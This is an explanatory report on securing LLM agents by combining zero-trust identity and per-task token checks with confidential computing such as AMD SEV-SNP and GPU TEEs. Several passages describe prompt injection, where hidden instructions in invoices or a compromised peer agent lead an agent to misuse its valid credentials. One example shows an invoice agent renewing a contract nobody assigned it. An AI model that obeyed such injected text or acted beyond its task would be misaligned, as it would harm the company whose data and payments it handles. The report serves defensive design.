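# Combining zero-trust architecture with confidential computing to secure AI agents

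## What zero trust, confidential computing and AI agents are

Zero trust and confidential computing are approaches to computer security that developed separately. Zero trust is a way of designing access control in which the system checks every request against current policy, regardless of where the request comes from. Confidential computing protects a program while it runs by keeping its memory in an area of the hardware that the machine's administrators cannot read. AI agents are programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next step and calls other software to carry it out. Engineers have a reason to combine the two approaches for agents, because an agent holds credentials and uses them repeatedly without supervision, often on somebody else's machine.

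The example throughout is a compliance agent that runs in a commercial cloud, reads a company's employee payment records, queries another firm's language model, calls an outside fraud-scoring tool, and asks a second agent for supporting documents. It simplifies an example that *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) uses to motivate its own design. In the paper's version, the second agent calls the fraud-scoring tool. Several parties control different parts of this system. The company wrote the agent's logic and owns the records, the model provider controls the language model, the tool's owner controls the fraud score, and the cloud operator runs the machine that hosts the agent.

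### Zero trust

Companies used to defend their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall kept strangers out, and anyone who had logged in could reach many machines and files. An attacker who got past the firewall could therefore move unhindered from machine to machine, which security engineers call lateral movement. Remote work and rented cloud servers made the problem worse because they left no single edge to defend. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, was arguing publicly against relying on a defended edge in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

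The standard definition of zero trust comes from *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207. It defines zero trust as a collection of concepts for making accurate, least-privilege access decisions for each request on a network that the defender treats as already compromised. Least privilege means that the requester gets only the permissions the task needs.

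Rose and colleagues use four main terms. A subject is whoever or whatever requests access. It can be a person, an application or another non-human entity, so the compliance agent is a subject. A resource is what the subject requests access to, such as the payment database or the fraud-scoring tool. The policy decision point decides whether to grant access, and the policy enforcement point opens, monitors and ends the connection. They divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which configures the enforcement point to carry it out.

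Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain what they call an implicit trust zone. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is considered equally trustworthy. The checkpoint cannot control what happens there. Zero trust shrinks this zone by moving the checks closer to each resource. The compliance agent, for example, would face one check at the payment database and another at the fraud-scoring tool, and permission to use the first would not give it access to the second.

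Zero-trust architecture is designed on the assumption that an attacker is already inside the company's network, so a request from that network must meet the same requirements as one from a café. Location may still be a factor in the access decision, along with others such as the time of day or the software version on the requesting device, but it cannot determine the decision alone.

NIST defines zero trust in terms of checking each request, but one of the seven tenets that follow the definition grants access per session and allows the requester's evaluation to have happened only "sometime recently". The difference is slight for an employee who opens one file. But an agent can make many different calls in a single session, and its purpose may change between the first and the last, so the stricter, per-request standard is the one that matters here.

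NIST has since moved towards covering software that requests access. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) applies the zero-trust model to services that carry their own identities, wherever they run. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a possible project, discusses agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would work alongside the existing zero-trust model.

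### Confidential computing

Data can be in transit across a network, at rest in storage, or in use while a processor works on it. Encryption is now routine for data in transit and at rest. Data in use is harder to encrypt because ordinary programs need unencrypted data to compute on. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Confidential computing* identifies processing in the cloud as a point where unauthorised people could read or alter data.

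Whoever controls a computer normally controls everything running on it. Putting the program in a container or a virtual machine does not change this, as Bursell (2026) points out in *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing*. Owning the data centre does not fully solve the problem either, because a system administrator, who rarely has the authority of the chief financial officer, could still take over that officer's agent on a standard machine. A thief who copies the private key an agent uses to authorise its actions gains every power the agent's owner delegated to it.

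Confidential computing closes this gap by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area. The definition in general use comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation. Its paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by performing the computation in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A TEE gives a level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot read or change the data inside it, or change the code. These parties may include other programs on the machine, its operating system, its administrators, the owner of the infrastructure, and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The protection has to start in hardware because a breach of any layer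 can undo the security of the layers above it.

"Attested" in the definition refers to remote attestation, in which the TEE sends a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the code loaded into it. The Consortium treats this ability as optional for a TEE, but its definition of confidential computing requires it. The requirement matters because a compromised host could otherwise pretend to protect a program while reading its data, as Schuster observes in *The relationship between zero trust and confidential computing*.

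The Consortium says it aims to make an attack by the platform's owner not worth the cost, and it does not claim to provide "absolute security". Its threat model excludes invasive laboratory attacks on the chip. It also excludes denial of service, so an operator who cannot read the agent's memory can still switch the agent off.

Adoption of confidential computing is at an early stage. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market researcher IDC, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. The word "enclave" can confuse readers because engineers often use it for a TEE, while in the NIST publication it means a group of resources behind a common gateway, such as a data centre, and does not imply that memory is protected.

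### AI agents

Forough and colleagues define an agentic system as an LLM-driven entity that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human intervention between steps. They divide it into five layers: perception, planning, memory, action and coordination.

Perception is how the compliance agent takes in the employee's request, the payment records, the fraud tool's score and the second agent's documents. All of this enters the context window, the text the LLM works from. In planning, the LLM uses that text to produce a next step, such as a database query or a request for another document. Memory includes the current context and data kept after the session ends, such as notes on earlier reviews. Forough and colleagues also count the model's weights as memory. Action means calling tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and is the main way the agent affects anything outside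 itself. Coordination means exchanging tasks and results with other agents.

In a conventional payment service, programmers fix the logic before any data arrive. If somebody types "approve this transfer and skip the audit" into the memo field, the service just stores the words. The compliance agent, however, reads the memo in the same stream of text as its own instructions, and the LLM may act on it. An attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads is called prompt injection. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), current LLMs enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

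Forough and colleagues go a little too far in saying that this has no meaningful counterpart in conventional services. Attackers have long used SQL injection to slip commands into databases through carelessly built web forms. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the user's input. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database then cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. No equivalent exists for English text that an LLM has to read to do its job.

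The second half of the problem is that much of what the compliance agent may do is written only as sentences, in its standing instructions and in the user's request. A conventional service calls another with a credential that specifies what it may do. An attacker who can influence how the LLM reads those sentences doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent already holds valid credentials and will use them for him. Rose and colleagues described a version of this in 2020, warning that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task on the attacker's behalf, though they were thinking of automated tools for network administration.

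### Four adversaries

Whether a defence works depends on the adversary. Forough and colleagues distinguish four, all of which could threaten the compliance agent.

The outside attacker has no access to the machine and can only supply content, such as an invoice containing a hidden instruction. Another tenant on the same physical machine does not control the hypervisor, but may try to infer the agent's secrets from traces in shared hardware, such as the timing of memory accesses. The infrastructure operator controls the hypervisor, the cloud management software and the hardware configuration, and so can read or alter any unprotected memory. An intruder who has taken over the cloud management software has the same powers. The fourth adversary is a compromised agent. If the document agent is malicious or under someone else's control, it can give the compliance agent false context or forge messages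 from other agents. The outside attacker can create this fourth adversary by injecting an instruction that the document agent follows.

Engineers designed confidential computing to protect workloads from the infrastructure operator. It also gives meaningful protection against other tenants, although isolating memory does not stop every leak through shared hardware. It offers narrower protection against a compromised agent, because the compliance agent can verify which code its partner runs but not whether the partner's answers are truthful. Bodea and colleagues make this limit explicit in their threat model, which treats models, tools and peer agents as untrusted until the system has checked them, and then assumes that each behaves as expected from its measurement (a cryptographic hash of its code and configuration).

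Zero trust is harder to place because the intruder its designers had in mind doesn't quite match any of the four. Rose and colleagues worry chiefly about someone who already has a foothold on the network, through a stolen account or a compromised device, and wants to spread. The compromised agent is the closest match. Zero trust confines it to the resources its own permissions cover, which is a real improvement over a network where one breach opens everything. The agent can still act freely within those permissions, and Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with a human-resources employee's credentials and computer may still get into the employee database.

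Zero trust offers much less protection against the operator. Rose and colleagues describe a variant in which approved applications run inside virtual machines or containers, to shield them from a possibly compromised host. But on ordinary hardware, as Bursell points out, whoever runs the host also controls those barriers.

The remaining attacker is an outsider who supplies content that the agent reads. Zero trust can refuse this attacker's own requests, but the attacker doesn't need to make any. The attacker can put harmful instructions in a document that the agent has permission to fetch, and a TEE will still run the model correctly as it follows them. Neither approach was designed to stop this kind of attack.

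### Two meanings of "zero trust"

Some vendors apply the name "zero trust" to confidential computing itself. The chip maker NVIDIA says the design in its *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* is zero-trust because it eliminates implicit trust in the host, treating the operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted. SUSE, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, acknowledges that the term traditionally concerned access control and networking, but extends it to running programs in encrypted, attested environments.

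The wider usage has some basis in the NIST text, where Rose and colleagues include hosting environments in the scope of the architecture and hold that no asset is inherently trusted. But a system could be "zero trust" in the vendors' sense and still fail a basic requirement of zero trust in NIST's. The second of NIST's seven tenets requires all communication to be secured, wherever it originates. NVIDIA says its design does not protect network connections between applications, and it leaves the applications to set up their own secure channels.

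Schuster, who writes for the confidential-computing vendor Edgeless Systems, distinguishes the two ideas, calling the encryption of running programs an "orthogonal addition" to the network encryption that zero trust already requires. From here on, "zero trust" has only the narrower NIST meaning of checking requests, and "confidential computing" means removing the host from the things one has to trust. Both still require some trust. Anyone who can rewrite the policy engine's rules can open the payment database, and attestation evidence is only as reliable as the processor maker's assurance about the hardware that signed it.

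## Checking an agent's identity and access at every request

A payroll officer asks the compliance agent to review one department's payments for March. The agent's first tool call queries the company's payment database. In many companies, it would make this call with an API key, a fixed string of characters kept in a configuration file. Anyone who copied the key could read the database until the company changed it, and the log would show only that someone had used the key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

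Zero trust replaces the key with a sequence of checks. The agent proves which program it is, exchanges that proof for a short-lived token limited to the March review, and sends the token with its query. A policy enforcement point in front of the database then allows or blocks the query.

### Getting an identity

The agent first needs a workload identity, which is a cryptographic identity for a running program instead of a person. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), together with related work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), as the most mature option. The SPIFFE project defines a format for names, a signed document that carries the name, and an interface for programs to fetch that document. SPIRE is the project's own implementation of the standard.

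An administrator first registers the compliance agent on the SPIRE server, along with the properties a program must have to receive the agent's identity. Identra's *What is SPIFFE?* gives as examples the cloud instance that hosts the program, the account it runs under, and the hash of its binary file. A loose rule such as "anything on this machine" would give the compliance agent's identity to every program there.

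SPIRE also runs a small helper program on each machine. Its developers call this program an agent too, so this report calls it the "node agent". According to the CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, SPIRE verifies both the machine and how the program got onto it. When the compliance agent starts, it requests its identity from the node agent over a local connection, without a password. The node agent looks up the calling program's properties and, if they match the registered ones, returns a document signed by the server. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that the node agent gets these documents from the server and caches them until a program requests one.

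SPIFFE calls the document an SVID, and it comes in two forms. One is an X.509 certificate, the type that websites use, which ties the agent's name to a public key. The agent holds the matching private key, so it can use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side shows a certificate and proves that it has its matching private key. The other form is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text that the agent attaches to a web request. Identra reports that, by default, the certificate lasts one hour and the JWT five minutes.

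The name inside an SVID looks like a web address, with the company's domain followed by a path for the compliance agent. The certificate vendor Evertrust points out that the name contains nothing about how SPIRE authenticated the program. The database therefore relies on the company having set up those checks properly.

SPIRE's developers call the checks "attestation", which can be confused with remote attestation. In an ordinary deployment, the node agent gets its information from the machine's operating system, and no TEE signs any evidence. A company can instead require hardware evidence before issuing the identity, as a later section explains.

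### Getting a token for the task

An SVID identifies the agent but doesn't show whether it is reviewing March payments as assigned or doing something else. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the critical limitation of workload identity, which proves that a trusted process is on the connection but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. The agent therefore needs another credential that describes the task.

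OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a way to issue an agent's credentials. The payroll officer's request creates a task, represented by a token that names the permitted purpose and scope. The issuer binds this token to both the officer and the running agent. The agent then exchanges it for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for one resource and action, such as reading the payment database or calling the fraud-scoring tool. The company can refuse the exchange before the agent holds any credential that would open the database.

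The usual machinery for this is OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without handing over their password. The company's authorisation server checks the agent's identity and the task, then signs a token. For the March review, the token might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | The payroll officer | Shows whose authority the agent is using |
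| Actor (`act`) | The compliance agent's SPIFFE name | Shows which program is making the request |
| Audience (`aud`) | The payment database | Stops the token from working elsewhere |
| Scope (`scope`) | Read one department's March payments | Limits what the agent can do |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 15 minutes after issue | Sets the end of the token's life |
| Confirmation (`cnf`) | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | Ties the token to the agent's private key |

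The subject and actor fields record both the officer's identity and the agent's in one token. If the agent borrowed the officer's login instead, the database log would show that she had read the records, and the agent could do anything she can, including approving payments. With both identities in the token, the company can require that both the officer and the agent have permission to read the records, and an investigator can tell the agent's queries from hers. This works well when a person hands work to one agent. Longer chains, in which one agent passes work to another, are harder, and OAuth 2.0 alone does not handle them.

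### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If the compliance agent accidentally writes its token to a log file, anyone who can read the file can query the database until the token expires.

A key-bound token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key, and the agent must use the matching private key to prove its identity each time it presents the token. It can do this through mutual TLS, where the proof is part of setting up the connection, or by signing each request. Beyond Identity's *The attacker gave Claude their API key* describes a signature that covers the web address, the type of request, a timestamp and a number used only once. A thief who copies the token from the log file cannot produce this signature, and someone who intercepts a signed request cannot change its destination or send it again the next day.

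Beyond Identity sells such a system and claims that the private key is "impossible to impersonate", but that depends on where the key is stored. If the agent keeps it in ordinary memory next to the token, anyone who can read that memory gets both. A company can instead keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM) or a trusted platform module (TPM), which signs data without releasing the key. But an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to get signatures from the device, just as the agent does.

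### Allowing or refusing the query

When the query arrives, the enforcement point checks the token's signature, audience and expiry, along with the proof that the sender has the private key. It blocks the query if any check fails. If they all pass, the policy decision point still has to decide whether policy permits this query now.

The simplest policies grant access by role. An administrator might give the compliance agent a role that can read payment records, with everything else refused by default. The agent could then read every department's records. Attribute-based policies also depend on circumstances such as the time, the sensitivity of the data or the current task. Such a policy could limit the agent to the department in the officer's request, so that a query for the directors' salaries would fail even though the agent's identity and role were valid.

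OpenAI illustrates the difference with an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. A policy that checks only the vendor and amount would allow the payment, whereas one tied to the task would send it to a person for approval. OpenAI also recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls, so the payment system itself enforces the payment threshold.

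### What "continuous" means in practice

Guidance on zero trust often calls for "continuous" verification. In practice, the system reconsiders an agent's access at particular moments: when a credential comes up for renewal, when a request arrives, or when someone reports a problem.

SPIRE renews a certificate halfway through its life, which by default is after 30 minutes (*Workload identity in a hurry*, 2026). The agent's program does not have to manage this. If an administrator has deleted the agent's registration in the meantime, the agent gets no new certificate and the old one soon expires. Renewing early leaves about half an hour to repair a broken SPIRE server before agents start losing their identities. If certificates lasted only a few minutes, the same fault would stop work within minutes.

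Between renewals, the decision point can use new information each time the agent sends a query. The payroll officer may have changed jobs since the last query, or a monitoring tool may have found malware on the agent's machine. But some risks appear only across several requests. Chris Webber of the access-management vendor Teleport, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security*, argues that a group of agents can do damage through actions that are each authorised individually. His company sells monitoring for this problem, but the argument holds because a check on one query cannot detect that twenty agents have each copied a twentieth of the database.

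Revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires, is difficult because a database can verify a signed token without contacting the server that issued it. Verifying tokens this way is fast and works even if the server is down, but the database will accept a revoked token until it is notified of the revocation. The company can make the database check every token with the server, which adds delay, or have the server notify every resource, which works only if the notices arrive. *Workload identity in a hurry* gives this difficulty as a reason for short-lived certificates. The standard ways of checking for revoked certificates are slow and unreliable, so it is simpler to let the certificate expire.

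OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Killing the compliance agent's process may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking the token does not stop a job the database has already begun. An incident responder has to do both, then check that any work the agent handed to other systems has also ended.

### How long a stolen token works

A stolen bearer token works until it expires or until the company detects the theft and revokes the token, whichever comes first. Write *L* for the token's remaining life when the thief takes it, *D* for the time the company needs to detect the theft, and *R* for the time it takes to revoke the token everywhere. The exposure window *W* is then:

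*W* = min(*L*, *D* + *R*)

ForkLog's *Anthropic Advocates Zero Trust Approach for AI Agent Security* reports that Anthropic's guide, discussed below, sets a target of detecting anomalies in critical systems within an hour. Suppose the company takes the full hour to detect a stolen token and then five minutes to revoke it. The table compares two tokens that a thief copies just after they are issued.

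| What happens after the theft | 15-minute token | 24-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and revocation take 5 minutes in total | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Detection and revocation take 65 minutes in total | 15 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Nobody notices the theft | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| The company revokes the token but the database never gets the notice | 15 minutes | 24 hours |

If a stolen token expires after 15 minutes, a company that takes an hour to notice the theft gains nothing by revoking it. With a 24-hour token, how long the thief keeps access depends mostly on how quickly the company detects the theft. The difference in access time is therefore largest when the theft goes undetected, and a careful thief will try to avoid detection.

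If a theft is equally likely at any point in the token's life, rather than just after issue, the average window for the 15-minute token falls to 7.5 minutes. When the response time *D* + *R* is shorter than the token's life *T*, the average window is (*D* + *R*) − (*D* + *R*)²/(2*T*). With a 65-minute response, the 24-hour token has an average window of about 63.5 minutes, close to its worst case of 65.

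A thief's script that sends one query a second could still send 900 queries before a 15-minute token expired, compared with 86,400 in 24 hours. The token's scope limits which data those queries can reach. Someone who stole the token for the March review could repeatedly read one department's payments for that month, but not its April payments.

The formula also assumes that the thief steals only one token. If he also steals the agent's SVID and private key, he may be able to obtain new tokens for as long as the SVID is valid. With SPIRE's one-hour default, he could request a last 15-minute token just before the SVID expired and keep his access for nearly 75 minutes. To estimate the exposure, a company should therefore start with the lifetime of the credential used to obtain tokens.

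### Current guidance and standards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a zero-trust guide for agents in May 2026. Its announcement, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), calls for cryptographic identities and permissions scoped to each task, and presents the controls in three tiers. The free download contains only eight of the guide's 34 pages, according to jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, so most of what is publicly known about the tiers comes from people who have seen more of the guide.

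Even the names of the tiers differ. Anthropic's announcement lists Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, while Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) and Sprinto's *Anthropic’s Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents* give Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Pomerium quotes a sentence from the guide that uses the latter names, which makes them the more likely ones. Its summary covers these controls among others:

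| | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens | X.509 certificates and mutual TLS | Identity held in an HSM or TPM, with attestation |
| Access | Roles, with refusal by default | Attribute-based decisions and temporary extra rights | A new decision at every action, and access that expires with the task |
| Isolation | Services accept only the callers their policy names | A sandbox for each agent | Confidential computing |

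Anthropic's guide calls for hardware-bound identity only in its top tier, which Pomerium describes as aspirational for most organisations. Confidential computing is in the same tier. Black & White Path's *Anthropic’s “Zero Trust for AI Agents” Ebook* gives AMD SEV and Intel TDX, two processor technologies for confidential VMs, as the guide's examples. Static API keys do not qualify even for the lowest tier. Pomerium adds that Anthropic expects the requirements to rise, with today's top tier becoming the middle one.

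Anthropic judges every control by whether it makes an attack impossible or only tedious, because tedium doesn't stop an automated attacker. Sprinto says expiring tokens pass this test. The blog post *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* accepts the test but argues that short-lived tokens fail it. The objection is sound for bearer tokens, because a thief can use a stolen one until it expires, and a script could send a query every second in that time. Binding the token to a key would stop a thief who has only the token, so under Anthropic's own test there is a good case for requiring key binding in the lowest tier.

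Official standards are less developed. NIST Special Publication 800-207A, by Chandramouli and Butcher, provides a basis for identifying an agent's process, but it covers cloud services in general. Otsuka and colleagues note that NIST's 2026 concept paper on agents contains no implementation guidance. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026.

The IETF's work on agents consists of drafts. OpenAI's August 2026 guide cites the third revision of one, "AI Agent Authentication and Authorization", and labels it an individual draft, not an IETF standard. In April, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed another IETF draft, AIMS, and found that it mostly combines existing standards and leaves important security questions open. They rate SPIFFE and the related IETF work as ready for use, but only for identity, since neither determines what an agent may do. They also found that MCP supports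 a newer version of OAuth but leaves identity out of scope. A company that builds what the March review describes therefore has to choose and connect the parts itself today.

### What these checks stop

The clearest gain is against stolen long-lived credentials. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes API keys as a primary target for state-sponsored hackers because the keys give lasting and often broad access. A key left in an old configuration file may still work years later, but the agent's 15-minute token will almost certainly have expired before anyone finds it there.

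The checks also make lateral movement harder. An intruder who takes over another server on the company's network can send packets to the payment database but has no token that the database will accept. This works only if the database itself checks the token. According to Pomerium, Anthropic's guide treats dividing up the network as only a backstop, because an attacker who reaches a network boundary can pass through it if the services beyond accept any caller.

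The agent has less excess privilege because it gets each permission only when a task needs it. Kurtz and Krawiecka call the goal "zero standing privilege", meaning that the agent has no access between tasks. If an attacker takes over the compliance agent between the March review and its next task, the attacker gets no access to the payment records. An attacker who takes it over during a task gets whatever access that task allows. An agent that misuses those valid permissions, for example because of a prompt injection, can pass every check described here.

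### What the operator of the machine can still do

All of these checks assume that only the compliance agent can use its token and private key. On an ordinary cloud server, the infrastructure operator can read both from the agent's memory and use them too.

Suppose a rogue administrator at the cloud company copies the memory of the agent's virtual machine during the March review. The copy contains the database token and its private key, so he can write and sign his own query. The token is genuine, unexpired and meant for this database, and the signature matches the key. The policy engine allows the query because it appears to come from a permitted agent acting for a permitted officer within the scope of the task. Also checking where the query comes from would not help, because he can send it from the agent's own machine.

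An administrator who controls the machine's operating system may not need to copy the key. SPIRE's node agent runs on the same machine and relies on the operating system to identify programs. The administrator can therefore make his own program look like the compliance agent, and SPIRE will issue it a valid SVID.

Keeping the private key in an HSM or TPM prevents the administrator from copying it, but he can still use his control of the machine to request signatures. Another approach is to keep credentials away from the agent. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* describes a broker that creates each secret when the agent needs it and inserts it into the connection, so the LLM never receives a password it could leak. If the broker runs elsewhere, the administrator cannot copy the database credential either. But the broker still has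 to authenticate the compliance agent, and he can impersonate the agent to the broker just as he could to the database. The payment records also end up in the agent's memory, where he can read them without making a request.

Short-lived tokens do not help much against this attacker, because when one expires, the agent obtains another and he copies that one too. He can do this for as long as he controls the machine, and detection may take a very long time because his queries can look just like the agent's. To end this exposure, the company has to keep the agent's keys, tokens and data in memory that he cannot read.

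## Keeping an agent's memory from the operator of the machine

A hypervisor can normally read and write all the memory of the virtual machines it runs, which is how the rogue administrator copied the agent's access token and private key. AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) removes that ability by turning a whole virtual machine into a TEE, called a confidential VM. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, AMD's server processors have offered SEV-SNP since 2021, and applications can move into a confidential VM without recompilation. The company could therefore run the compliance agent there without rewriting it.

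The hypervisor still decides when the confidential VM runs and how much memory it gets. AMD (2020) nevertheless assumes that the hypervisor, the host's device drivers and every other virtual machine are malicious and may be working together.

### One memory access on an AMD processor

Suppose the compliance agent receives its access token for the payment database and stores it in memory. When the VM started, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generated a random encryption key for that VM alone. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the key then goes to the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the processor and the memory chips. The key travels over a hardware connection that the hypervisor cannot use.

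The agent's access token stays unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches. The memory controller encrypts it as it leaves the chip. Every memory request carries a tag for the VM that made it, and the controller uses the tag to select that VM's key. An administrator who copies the VM's memory gets only ciphertext. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so an encrypted block moved to another location won't decrypt correctly.

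Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from interfering with the agent's memory. A VM uses its own memory addresses, and the hypervisor keeps the table that translates them into locations in the memory chips. The hypervisor could change this table so that an address the agent has used leads to a different page (a 4 KB block of memory), which is called remapping.

In a replay attack, the hypervisor replaces current data in memory with an older copy. Suppose the agent keeps a list of payees that the fraud-scoring tool has rejected. The hypervisor copies the encrypted page before the agent adds a name, then restores the copy afterwards. The old page decrypts correctly because its key and address haven't changed, and the rejected payee disappears from the list. The hypervisor doesn't need to decrypt the page, although AMD notes that replay works better if the attacker knows what the old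 data was.

AMD's two earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES, could not prevent either attack. SEV-SNP adds the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for each page of physical memory. The entry records which VM owns the page, the address where it should appear in that VM's memory, and whether the VM has accepted it. The processor checks this entry whenever the VM uses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write to any page. It doesn't need to check the hypervisor's reads, because they return only ciphertext.

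A remapping attack would now go as follows:

1. The rejected payees are on physical page X. The table says that X belongs to the agent's VM at address A and that the VM has accepted it.
2. The hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the same VM at address A. It is allowed to do this because it hands out memory, but the processor automatically marks Y as not accepted.
3. The hypervisor changes its translation table so that A leads to Y.
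4. The agent reads address A. The processor finds that the VM has not accepted Y and raises an exception instead of returning data.
5. The VM's operating system had already accepted a page at A, so the exception means that the hypervisor has swapped the page. The operating system should shut the VM down.

The last step depends on software. Asad and colleagues warn that an operating system must never accept the same address twice, because the hypervisor could then switch between X and Y at any time.

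The table also stops replay. The hypervisor cannot write the old ciphertext back to page X because the VM owns X. If the hypervisor takes X away from the VM, restores the old data and assigns the page again, the processor clears the acceptance mark and the agent's next read fails. According to AMD, a VM that reads a private page is guaranteed to get either the value it last wrote there or an exception.

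The processor's registers may also contain part of the agent's private key while the agent is signing a request. When control passes to the hypervisor, the processor saves the registers to memory so that the VM can resume later. The original SEV saved them unencrypted. SEV-ES encrypts them, and SEV-SNP also stops the hypervisor from overwriting them.

The VM still relies on the hypervisor for tasks such as reaching a disk or network card. It makes these requests through shared pages that both can read, and includes only what the task requires. It should also check the responses where it can. For example, it can compare the processor features the hypervisor reports with a list fixed when the VM was launched.

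These protections slow ordinary programs only slightly. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports a slowdown of about 4% on a general processor benchmark and 2% on server-side Java, both on AMD's 2021 generation of processors.

The company must still trust AMD's chip and firmware, and it must partly trust the cloud company. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP protects against a cloud company that controls the hypervisor, but its design assumes that the company won't use its access to the hardware to tamper with the running machine. The hypervisor can also see which memory pages the agent uses and when. A later section covers attacks that exploit these gaps.

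### How other processors draw the boundary

The main alternatives differ mostly in how much software they enclose. All the enclosed software can access the agent's secrets, so enclosing more of it means trusting more code.

| Platform | What it encloses | Software the company must trust inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One application or part of one | The application, often with a small library that replaces the operating system |
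| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The application, a full operating system and its services |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The same as for TDX |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, called a realm | The same as for TDX |

All four also require trust in the processor and its firmware. SGX has the smallest trusted computing base but is harder to use for complicated software, such as an agent with many libraries. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the Llama 2 language model on Intel processors and found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX.

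In their measurements on a single processor, SGX reduced throughput by about 5–6% compared with an unprotected machine, and TDX, the larger enclosure, reduced it by 6–11%. Part of TDX's reduction came from running in a virtual machine, which lowered throughput by 2–5% even without confidential computing. When they spread the model over two processors, TDX's reduction rose to 12–24%, partly because the hardware encrypts data passing between the processors.

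### Extending the boundary to the GPU

Most large language models run on GPUs, which have their own memory. SEV-SNP's ownership check also applies to devices, so by default a GPU cannot fetch a prompt from the agent's private memory. The VM has to put the prompt in a shared page, where the hypervisor can read it.

NVIDIA's H100 GPU, released before the current Blackwell and Rubin generations, uses encryption to protect data passing between it and the confidential VM. The NVIDIA driver runs inside the VM and sets up an authenticated, encrypted session with the GPU. NVIDIA explains that the driver encrypts data before placing it in a shared "bounce buffer", where the GPU reads it. The driver also encrypts and signs the commands and programs it sends, so the hypervisor cannot substitute its own.

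Once the data arrive, the GPU decrypts them into a protected region of its memory. Only the GPU's copying hardware can write outside that region, and it encrypts everything it sends out. The H100 does not encrypt the contents of the region. CPU-based TEEs do encrypt their main memory, so Chrapek and colleagues consider them stricter.

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in GPU memory. It affected some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, which did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. The researchers used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They did not find it on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested, but the flaw showed that a GPU has to clear old data as well as block access to data in use.

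A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. For the H100 and H200, one NVIDIA mode places eight GPUs and their four switches in one confidential VM but leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic.

Sources disagree on whether Blackwell's data-centre GPUs also encrypt their main memory, called HBM. Chrapek and colleagues say that the B100 does, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data in the B200's memory as encrypted. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor, says HBM stays unencrypted. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to slow the GPU noticeably, but Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown in its calculations. This result fits Tinfoil's account better but doesn't settle the question. NVIDIA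 says that a different Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic to its external memory chips.

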